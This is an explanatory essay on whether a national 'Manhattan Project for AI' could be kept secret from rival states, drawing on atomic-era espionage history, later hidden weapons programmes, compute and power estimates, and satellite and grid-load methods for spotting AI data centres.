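# Would a Manhattan Project for AI be detectable, and what would make a national AI programme destabilising?

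## What would a national AI programme be, and how big?

A national AI programme is an effort, directed or largely paid for by a state, to build the most capable artificial intelligence of its day. Its proponents usually model it on the Manhattan Project, in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. That project secretly concentrated money, scientists and factories on one technical goal. An AI programme could concentrate resources in the same way without being secret. It is unclear whether it could be kept secret, since it would need enormous buildings, as much electricity as a city and hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whether rival governments race, sabotage the programme or go to war depends partly on what they can learn about it and what they fear it is for. Some writers reject the comparison with the Manhattan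 Project altogether. Gibbons (2026), for example, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

### American proposals, and what exists

The most direct proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. The first recommendation in its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but the Commission defines it as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence.

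The commissioners asked Congress to give the government authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to honour them. They also asked Congress to have the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that lets the Pentagon move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The recommendation does not specify a budget, propose a government laboratory or call for secrecy.

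The Department of Energy, which grew out of the Manhattan Project and still runs its laboratories, took up the comparison early in 2025. The department's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project" at a session that brought more than 1,000 of its scientists together with staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reports a similar post by Wright on X some months later, but neither remark created a programme.

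In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order of 24 November, President Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The effort is a science programme, and the order does not mention AGI. The order directs the Energy Department to join its supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and the federal government's scientific datasets into one platform, where researchers can train AI models for particular sciences and use AI to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. Much of this is "subject to available appropriations", meaning that the order provided no new money of its own.

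Federal commitments to the Genesis Mission had grown to more than $5 billion by July 2026, with a first batch of 278 projects and a consortium of over 340 members, most of them companies and universities (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). In October the Department of Energy announced 12 more awards worth $159 million, bringing the year's total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The winners will simulate a fusion device, map the structures of RNA molecules and look for geothermal heat. The mission's declared aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

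So the nearest thing to a national AI programme that Washington has announced is not the race to AGI that the Commission wanted. But the department now calls its tools "Super Intelligence", and a foreign analyst who read the headline and skipped the list of projects could mistake the programme for such a race. The mission does have a military side, as Burt also lists faster design of weapons systems among its official challenges.

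### What China says it wants

Beijing's published policy suggests that it is not racing to build AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, not to reach AGI. The 2017 national plan and the later "AI Plus" initiative both have that purpose. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk of reaching AGI. Chan uses the phrase "Manhattan Project-like" for China's drive to make its own advanced chips after American export controls cut it off from the best foreign ones.

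Others read the policy similarly, with reservations. An essay in American Affairs argues that Beijing undoubtedly wants to lead in AI but that the Chinese state measures success differently. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that the U.S. chases the frontier while China focuses on applications, but warns that this contrast hides deeper questions, such as how well each economy can absorb the technology. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is more alarmed, describing a Party that wants to dominate future technologies and is developing AI for unmanned weapons, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare".

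Official plans and budgets are good evidence of what a government tells its ministries to do, but they cannot rule out a hidden effort alongside the open one. Some Americans assume China has one. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", said Michael Kuiken, a member of the Commission, in remarks reported by The Washington Times (2025). He added that Americans should assume so "at all times". This is a cautious rule for planners, but it is a flawed way to find out what China is doing because no observation could count against it. An analyst who finds no secret programme concludes that it is well hidden.

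### Three forms a programme could take

People use "Manhattan Project for AI" for at least three arrangements, which look very different from abroad.

*State support for private companies* means that the government funds companies, buys from them, lends them laboratories and removes obstacles, while the companies own the chips and build the models. Genesis fits this description, though it also includes universities and national laboratories. The Commission's proposal fits as worded, but contracts on that scale and priority access to supplies would give Washington a good deal of control.

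In a *centralised public project*, the government would openly pool the private sector's computing power and direct it at one goal, but nobody has set one up.

In a *covert programme*, the state tries to hide that the effort exists, or at least where its main sites are. None of the American proposals above is for such a programme.

These types of programme can overlap, because a government could hide a programme inside a publicly known arrangement, for instance by renting part of a company's well-known site for work that neither discloses.

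### Chips, training and data centres

The AI systems discussed here are models, which are very large collections of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train a model by feeding it vast amounts of text and other data while a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. A large training run uses many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Producing a single answer with the finished model takes little computation, but serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies around the clock to write software, can occupy as many chips as the training did. The same chips can usually either train or run a model.

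Compute is the processing power that both jobs use. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and they count the equipment in chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, named after the H100 chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

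Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. An H100 and its share of the surrounding server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so a million H100s need more than a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies keep them in data centres, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes as warehouses packed with specialised chips. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years.

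### How big could it get?

The most careful public estimate comes from Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. They imagine a centralised American project that pools private compute, and leave open how secret it would be. It would spend 0.8% of American GDP, about $244 billion a year today, for three years. That is the share the Apollo moon programme took, and twice the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4%, which would be about $122 billion a year today.

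From there the calculation is short. They assume that 80% of the money buys hardware, that a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and that this improves by 30% a year. The training run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, and coarser arithmetic doubles the output:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

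They check this estimate by counting chips. American AI hardware was then worth about $99 billion, and Nvidia's sales trend implied about $230 billion more each year. Pooled, this hardware would equal 27 million H100s and could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times that used for the largest model known in July 2025.

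The two routes give similar answers because Apollo-scale spending was roughly what American companies were going to spend on chips anyway. Much of the gain therefore comes from putting existing compute under one organisation. Berg and Ho reckon that this pooling alone would bring such a run forward by about one year, and that the full project would bring it forward by about two. They assume political support, and say that the estimate could be made wrong by a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips, by price rises from the extra demand, or by the months of trial runs that engineers need before a big one.

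They estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7. They think the government could supply this at a single site by using gas plants already planned for 2027 and emergency powers to put its own orders first.

That power figure looks low compared with existing sites. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in early November was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, with 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was second with 946 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that it has 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 gigawatts. Newer chips are more efficient, but even at the ratio planned for Meta's Hyperion site in 2028, the same computing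 power would need about 12 gigawatts. All these numbers are rough. Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and another version of its list gives Colossus 2 1,246 megawatts.

Kuiken's own idea of the cost was far smaller: $10 billion to $30 billion "over the course of years".

| | Money | H100-equivalents | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
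| Kuiken's estimate for an AGI project | $10–30 billion over several years | none given | none given | The Washington Times |
| Genesis Mission, July 2026 | over $5 billion in federal commitments | none given | none given | Burt |
| Centralised US project, end of 2027 | $244 billion a year | 27 million | 7.4 GW | Berg and Ho |
| Four US technology companies, plans for 2026 | $650 billion | none given | none given | Chan |
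| New Carlisle, November 2026 | none given | 818,000 | 1.04 GW | Epoch AI |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | none given | 1.1 million | 0.95 GW | Epoch AI |

Kuiken's budget of $30 billion is less than 5% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. It would buy about one leading data centre, since these cost tens of billions of dollars according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A programme of that size could steer the industry but hardly replace it, and it would not stand out on a map of data centres. Berg and Ho's project would stand out if the government put it in one place, because even at 7.4 gigawatts it would draw more than three times the power planned for the largest site now under construction. If the same chips were spread over the companies' existing campuses, they would look much like normal commercial operations.

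Private construction also changes how large a site must be to stand out as a state project. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, so a site that would have looked like a state project two years ago is now an ordinary corporate one. China's known sites are smaller. Alibaba's at Zhangbei held about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. Those chips generally deliver less computing per watt than American ones, so the site would have less compute than a one-gigawatt site using American chips.

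### What a rival would want to know

A foreign intelligence service that looks at all this has four separate things to find out.

- **Existence:** is there a national programme at all?
- **Place and size:** which sites belong to it, and how much compute do they hold?
- **Purpose:** is it for science, commerce or weapons, or is it a bid for a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose one state's will on all rivals?
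- **Progress:** how capable are its models now, and how soon will better ones arrive?

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. A leaked budget can reveal that a programme exists without revealing where it is. The location and approximate size of the New Carlisle data centre are public, but a single data centre may serve many users and jobs at once, so its size does not show what it is for. The amount of compute a programme has does not determine its progress either, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less. Genesis's existence, participants and stated purpose are all public, but a suspicious government could still doubt that the stated purpose is the only one.

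A government can conclude that a threatening programme exists when it does not (a false alarm), or fail to notice one that does (a missed detection).

The information a government needs also depends on the action it is considering. Preventive action is an attack or sabotage meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while preemptive action is meant to forestall a blow that the attacker believes is imminent. Both require some knowledge of where the target is. To justify preventive action, a government must also judge the rival's purpose, meaning what it would do with its strength some years from now. The case for preemption depends on how far the rival has progressed, which a government has little time to check if it believes the blow is close.

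## Who found out about the first Manhattan Project?

Most Americans, including most of the project's workers, learned what the Manhattan Project was for on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Germany's leading nuclear physicists, by then prisoners in England, heard the news on the BBC that evening. In October 1941, before the US Army set up the project, Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report on how to build an atomic bomb.

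Historians could piece together the Soviet side only after the Cold War. David Holloway's 1996 article *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes how Russian archives and surviving participants made this possible. Holloway, a historian at Stanford, interviewed several of those participants, including Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos and whose role stayed secret until the 1980s.

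### What there was to see

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most of them worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee or Hanford in Washington State. Factories at Oak Ridge separated the rare form of uranium that works in a bomb from the common form, and reactors at Hanford made plutonium, which also works in a bomb. The laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the weapon, was much smaller.

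Oak Ridge grew into a town of about 75,000 people that did not appear on maps. It used about 1% of American electricity, or roughly 300 megawatts at the peak, though popular accounts often claim it used a seventh. That was a very large load for one site in the 1940s, but the New Carlisle data centre now has more than three times as much.

Few outsiders could have noticed any of this. Reconnaissance satellites did not exist until 1960, and wartime America was full of new, guarded factories. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, worked hard to keep the project from Congress because he feared it would cut off the money. The historian Alex Wellerstein finds that Groves's security system worked well against Germany and American politicians but badly against the Soviet Union. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies and distrusted each other.

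### Flyorov and the missing articles

Foreign readers could see one trace of the project, a gap in the published research on fission. Scientists discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, at the end of 1938 and at first published freely about it. Some physicists then began withholding results so that Germany could not use them. After Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California discovered plutonium in December 1940, it sent two letters to the journal Physical Review, but the details did not appear until after the war (Inference, 2021, reviewing Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*).

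Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Soviet forces. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical note, he came across recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western physicists were building a nuclear weapon and that their governments had classified the work, and he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

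Flyorov was right, but his inference was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Soviet nuclear physicists had also stopped publishing, but because most nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. Khariton and a colleague, Yakov Zeldovich, calculated that year that about ten kilograms of uranium would be enough for a bomb, and they never published the paper because of the invasion, as Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). An American who read the Soviet journals in early 1942 could have reasoned as Flyorov did and raised a false alarm, since there was no Soviet bomb project until that autumn.

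Even when the inference is correct, it shows only that a project exists. Flyorov could not tell from missing articles where the work was going on, how big it was or how far it had got.

Soviet intelligence had warned Moscow about the British and American effort before Flyorov sent his letter, shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. Holloway traces Stalin's decision to start a small research project to a separate report about German work on a bomb. That report led the physicist Abram Ioffe to draft an order for the project, which Stalin signed on 28 September 1942. The army released Flyorov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed what he suspected.

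### What the spies passed on

In July 1941 a committee of six British physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work would take two or three years. The report persuaded Churchill to go ahead, and Roosevelt was briefed on it in October. A copy reached Moscow the same month through John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge Five, who spied for the Soviet Union. A Jamestown Foundation article about a book based on Soviet intelligence files also names Cairncross as the first to betray valuable atomic information, but dates this to the end of 1941.

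The Soviet leadership did nothing with the report for almost a year, because the German army was closing in on Moscow and a weapon that would take three years to build was not a priority. Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the police and intelligence services, also thought the Cambridge spies' material was too good to be true and suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the new project, first saw the MAUD report in late 1942. He judged that good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had believed.

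The most useful material came later, from inside the American project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, went to Los Alamos with a British team in 1944. He gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and warned that plutonium atoms split spontaneously, a problem Soviet scientists could not have found for themselves because they had no plutonium to test. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, separately supplied the bomb's design. Because the two sources agreed, Moscow was more confident that the design was not American disinformation. Other agents provided plans of a plant at Oak Ridge and a tiny sample of enriched uranium. The spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees but handed over about 10,000 pages altogether.

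Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet intelligence understood the American project well in outline by early 1945. Its information about the project's progress was good but not exact. One Soviet document gave 10 July 1945 as the date of the first test and predicted an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July and was about four times as powerful as predicted.

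Soviet intelligence seems to have known much less about how the Americans meant to use the bomb. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to use it against Japan, and he believes that Hiroshima took Stalin by surprise. While Stalin knew only that the Americans were building a bomb, he kept his own project small, with perhaps 1,000 people in early 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima he made it the state's highest priority, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people. The end of the war with Germany also freed people and money for the project, so the shock of Hiroshima does not explain all of the increase.

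The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, closely modelled on the American plutonium design, in August 1949. Holloway estimates that without espionage the test would have come in 1951 or 1952, two to three years later. This is a historian's judgement, not a calculation. Another historian, Michael Gordin, points out that Soviet scientists went to great lengths to check the stolen data. He thinks it is an open question whether the data saved them any time, but accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty.

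A lack of uranium, as well as of information, held up the Soviet programme. In 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. A Soviet team searching occupied Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town, and Kurchatov estimated that the find saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

### Why Germany missed it

The German nuclear project employed only about 1,000 people. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what it would take to build a bomb, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the scientists were not serious. Germany did not obtain the MAUD report, and its scientists did not do the research the report was based on.

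After the war the British held Heisenberg and his colleagues in a country house, Farm Hall, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the BBC reported Hiroshima at six o'clock, Heisenberg suggested that some "dilettante" had fooled the Americans. He accepted the news after the nine o'clock bulletin, but was still unclear about how much uranium a bomb would need. Historians disagree about whether he had got the physics wrong, had not tried very hard, or had known the answer and hidden it, as one of them argues.

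Germany's leading expert did not believe that the Allies could have built a bomb. This probably helps to explain why Germany missed the project, because a government has little reason to search for something its own experts consider out of reach. The Americans overestimated Germany's chances of building a bomb, and that fear was one of their main reasons for building their own.

### Later secret programmes

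Governments have since hidden programmes of very different sizes. In the table, the time hidden runs from roughly when work began until the programme became public. For the Soviet biological programme, it ends when a Western government first received a detailed account.

| Programme | What there was to notice | Time hidden | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 130,000 workers, two factory sites, about 300 megawatts at Oak Ridge | About three years from the public, none from Moscow | Spies, then Hiroshima |
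| Soviet biological weapons | Tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites that passed for civilian laboratories and drug factories | About 16 years, to 1989 | A defector |
| Natanz, Iran | Underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | About two years, to 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | Tunnels in a mountain for about 3,000 centrifuges | About three years, to 2009 | Western intelligence services |
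| Chinese missile silos | Two desert fields with over 100 silos each | From a few months to just over a year, to 2021 | Commercial satellite images |
| Chinese lithography project | One factory floor, and thousands of engineers spread over many organisations | About six years, to 2025 | Insiders who spoke to Reuters |

The Soviet biological programme was among the largest and stayed hidden the longest, so size alone does not explain these differences. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its work on them behind Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines, which require much of the same equipment. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not establish which account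 was true. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it from the inside.

Iran built Natanz and Fordow to hold centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. An exiled opposition group exposed Natanz at a press conference in August 2002. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed Fordow in September 2009, a few days after Iran admitted to international inspectors that it was building a second plant. The three countries' intelligence services had been watching the site for some time.

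The Chinese missile silos are the clearest case of detection by satellite. Private analysts found one silo field in June 2021, and researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found another a few weeks later, both in images from the company Planet. Writing in Good Authority, Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg note that Planet had more than 200 satellites and claimed to photograph all the land on Earth every day. They think the US government probably knew of the silos long before and kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid pressure for a tougher policy. They also suggest that Beijing may have wanted the silos to be seen. China could be moving a few missiles among many silos, in which case the images would show how much it had built without revealing how many missiles it had.

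The lithography project is the closest of these cases to AI. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former engineers of the Dutch company ASML built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines print the smallest circuits on advanced chips, and only ASML sells them. The prototype filled almost a whole factory floor and began working in early 2025, but had not yet produced a usable chip. The government runs the project, and the electronics company Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and institutes across the country.

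To preserve secrecy, recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work, even with former colleagues they recognised. Huawei kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing, and intermediary companies sometimes disguised who was buying the parts. But some evidence of the work was public. One former ASML specialist's team filed eight patents on the necessary light sources in 18 months, and an institute involved in the work advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers.

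An outsider could have worked out from these traces that China was trying to build such a machine, which Beijing's public goals for its chip industry suggested anyway. It was much harder to tell how far the work had got. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, when the prototype was already running. Reuters learned of the prototype from unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese authorities did not comment. Foreign governments may have known earlier. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a China watcher who suggested that the affair was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

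The table can include only programmes that somebody found, so none of this shows how often secret programmes are discovered. Undiscovered programmes may have been smaller, better disguised or luckier in their staff.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Two recent critics think the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to AI. Their objections are mostly political, but they also bear on what a rival could detect.

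The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that AI differs from the bomb in its "political economy". He also summarises his October 2026 column for the Financial Times, which the newspaper Al Bayan printed in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*. In his account, the Manhattan Project was the model of industrial policy run by government experts. AI grew up in private companies, out of the technology and business of search engines and online advertising. The companies first paid for it from their own cash and now depend on Wall Street. Tooze also cites a colleague's observation that halting the AI boom might crash the stock market, whereas halting the bomb project would not have.

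This difference makes a state programme harder to recognise. There was no commercial nuclear industry in 1943, so a physicist who learned what the Oak Ridge plants did would have known that they were for a weapon. A giant data centre has an obvious commercial explanation, which a government could use as cover, as the Soviet Union did with vaccines. But companies that borrow on this scale have to tell investors what they are building. Groves had to hide his spending from Congress, and a government that secretly took over several AI companies would also have to hide the takeover from their shareholders and lenders. A programme paid for entirely from a military budget would not have that problem.

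Tooze also objects that the first atomic bombs could destroy a city but not a civilisation, and that people began to fear human extinction only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. This affects how frightened a rival might be, but not what it could find out about the project.

Gibbons accepts part of the nuclear comparison. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the heads of AI companies can likewise decide alone to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. But she points out that the harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it, and she quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of such a powerful tool. Release also lets a foreign government learn about a model by asking it questions, whereas nobody outside the Manhattan Project could try out its product before the first test. A foreign government cannot question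 a model that the developer keeps for itself, and a covert programme would have no reason to release anything.

Flyorov's method works badly for AI. Companies already keep their methods secret from competitors. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it did not publish the model's size or training method. If researchers at such a company stop publishing, they may just as well be protecting a product as working on a secret state project.

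The history of espionage applies much better to AI. People with inside knowledge exposed the bomb's design, the Soviet biological programme and the Shenzhen laboratory, each time supplying details that no photograph could have shown. An AI programme would also need people who understood what they were building, however well it disguised its sites. Whether their information changed anything would depend on who received it. Beria, for example, received an accurate report in 1941 but took it for a trap.

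## Can satellites and power meters find an AI data centre?

There were no satellites to photograph Oak Ridge when General Groves ran the Manhattan Project. Today anyone can order pictures of almost any place on Earth from companies such as Airbus and Planet, and governments have their own satellites, which take sharper pictures. Much of an AI data centre's power and cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

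*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a detailed public guide to what this equipment looks like from above. It was published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), whose researchers also found one of the Chinese silo fields. The guide mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The resolution an analyst needs depends on the feature they are looking for. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a 50-centimetre picture is sharper than a 10-metre one.

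### Land, halls and power equipment

Builders begin by clearing land, which is visible in satellite images with 10-metre resolution. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply such images often and for free. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, land clearing began in November 2021 and the first building began operating in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, so an observer could have had more than two years' notice. But cleared land looks much the same whether it is meant for a data centre, a warehouse or a housing estate.

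The halls that hold the chips are usually the largest buildings on the site, with flat or gently sloping roofs that are often white. Identifying them and the equipment around them requires a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, according to FAS. Warehouses have the same shape, but they tend to have lorries and loading bays around the edges and little power or cooling equipment. An ordinary satellite camera cannot see inside once the roof is on, but earlier pictures of the foundations may show where the rows of computers will stand.

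The halls normally have a substation next to them, which lowers the voltage of electricity from the grid. In the United States it looks like an open grey lot with steel frames, cables and box-shaped transformers. In China and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, it may be inside a building. A substation beside a large hall may instead serve the factory next door.

Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls and look like long, pale shipping containers. They have no fans on top, which helps analysts tell them from cooling units. A factory or hospital may also have a few generators, so long, regular rows are better evidence of a data centre than any one machine. Some sites also generate their main power with gas turbines, which are larger and have round exhaust stacks.

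### Cooling equipment and heat

Cooling equipment is the most useful of these clues because it shows that a building produces unusual heat and roughly how much. Cooling towers release heat by evaporating water and have fans several metres across. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with a grid of smaller fans, which analysts can count only in images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres or better. Large offices, hospitals and factories also have cooling equipment, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on the combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation to tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

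Some data centres lack the most obvious part of that combination. Amazon's standard halls have no cooling fans clearly visible from above, yet a single hall can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Infrared cameras can show whether a data centre's cooling is running. SatVu, which sells infrared satellite images, offers a resolution of 3.5 metres in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), sharp enough to show which parts of a site are warm. It launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. SatVu advertises the images as a way for investors to learn when a data centre starts work, which it says is "often visible days or weeks before public announcements". This is a sales claim, but a drone survey in SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*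 shows that the principle works at close range. The survey looked at a 50-megawatt building at Vineland with a reported start date of October 2025. Cooling units were on the roof, but all of them were cold, so the building was not yet running.

Heat alone does not show what is producing it. SatVu's own example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where computers compete to earn cryptocurrency. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that a mine there uses 700 megawatts, about as much as a leading AI site. Cruder temperature readings can also mislead, because satellites measure the temperature of whatever surface they see. As the blogger Andy Masley points out, a data centre can look hotter than the land around it simply because it is a building.

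### The electrical load

An analyst with a utility's records could look for a customer that uses a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less at night. Engineers measure this steadiness by the load factor, the average load divided by the peak. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives a load factor of 98.7% over a typical day for a data centre that trains models, and 92.3% for one that runs finished models. Both numbers come from computer-generated load profiles, not real meters. Epoch AI puts the average use of real AI data centres at 60–80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. These findings are compatible because a site can draw power steadily below its capacity.

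Many other customers have flat loads because they run around the clock, including aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and bitcoin mines. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with an estimated 10,275 megawatts between them, some as large as 500 megawatts.

However, an AI data centre's power use varies more from second to second than a smelter's. In a training run, thousands of chips work in step, and many can fall idle together. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes power falling from nearly full load towards 20–25% within seconds and recovering just as fast. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) contrasts these rapid, patterned swings with the smooth demand of steady industrial plants. Meter readings taken every second might therefore distinguish training from smelting,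 but hourly readings would hide the difference.

A foreign government can photograph a site by satellite without permission, but it would need the utility's cooperation, a spy or a hacker to read the site's power meter. Even then, the reading would not include electricity that the site generates for itself.

### Ajman and Colossus

FAS tested satellite evidence on two known sites. In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, an Emirati company, announced a 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman, with 20 halls of five megawatts each. Khazna said it had already broken ground and would open the site by the third quarter of 2025. A free Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, which supports the claim that Khazna had broken ground.

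The later claims matched the pictures less well. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The frame was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna's April update also gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, which fits the pictures much better than the original date.

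The Colossus data centre in Memphis, with about 200,000 chips, belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. According to FAS, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. FAS counted 12 in a satellite picture from October, by which time xAI had permission for 15 permanent turbines.

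The Memphis case also shows how well an analyst can estimate power capacity from equipment. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. Another was about the same size, so FAS inferred that it too could supply about 150 megawatts, and the utility's announcements confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much rougher, at 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300.

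Satellite pictures can evidently correct a company's reports of its construction progress, but neither case tests whether an analyst could have found the site without being told about it. FAS itself considers ordinary satellite pictures poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings may be too generic.

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could track and regulate compute, argued that satellite pictures were of limited use for tracking the spread of compute because it is hard to tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. FAS replies that analysts can still use the pictures to verify construction and broadly estimate capacity. Epoch AI's later results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power but right about chips, whose number and type analysts still have to infer from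 other evidence.

### From chips to cooling towers, and back

Epoch AI measures a site's cooling equipment to estimate the site's power, then uses that figure to estimate compute and cost. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that power is often unknown at first and that cooling is a good guide to it.

It is easier to follow the calculation forwards. Suppose a programme has 100,000 H100 chips, at 1.3 kilowatts each with their servers. Epoch AI adds 14% for the other computing equipment:

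100,000 × 1.3 kW × 1.14 ≈ 148 MW

Cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise the whole site's peak to 1.2–1.4 times that, or about 178 to 207 megawatts. Some of the losses also become heat indoors, so the cooling system has to remove between 148 and 207 megawatts.

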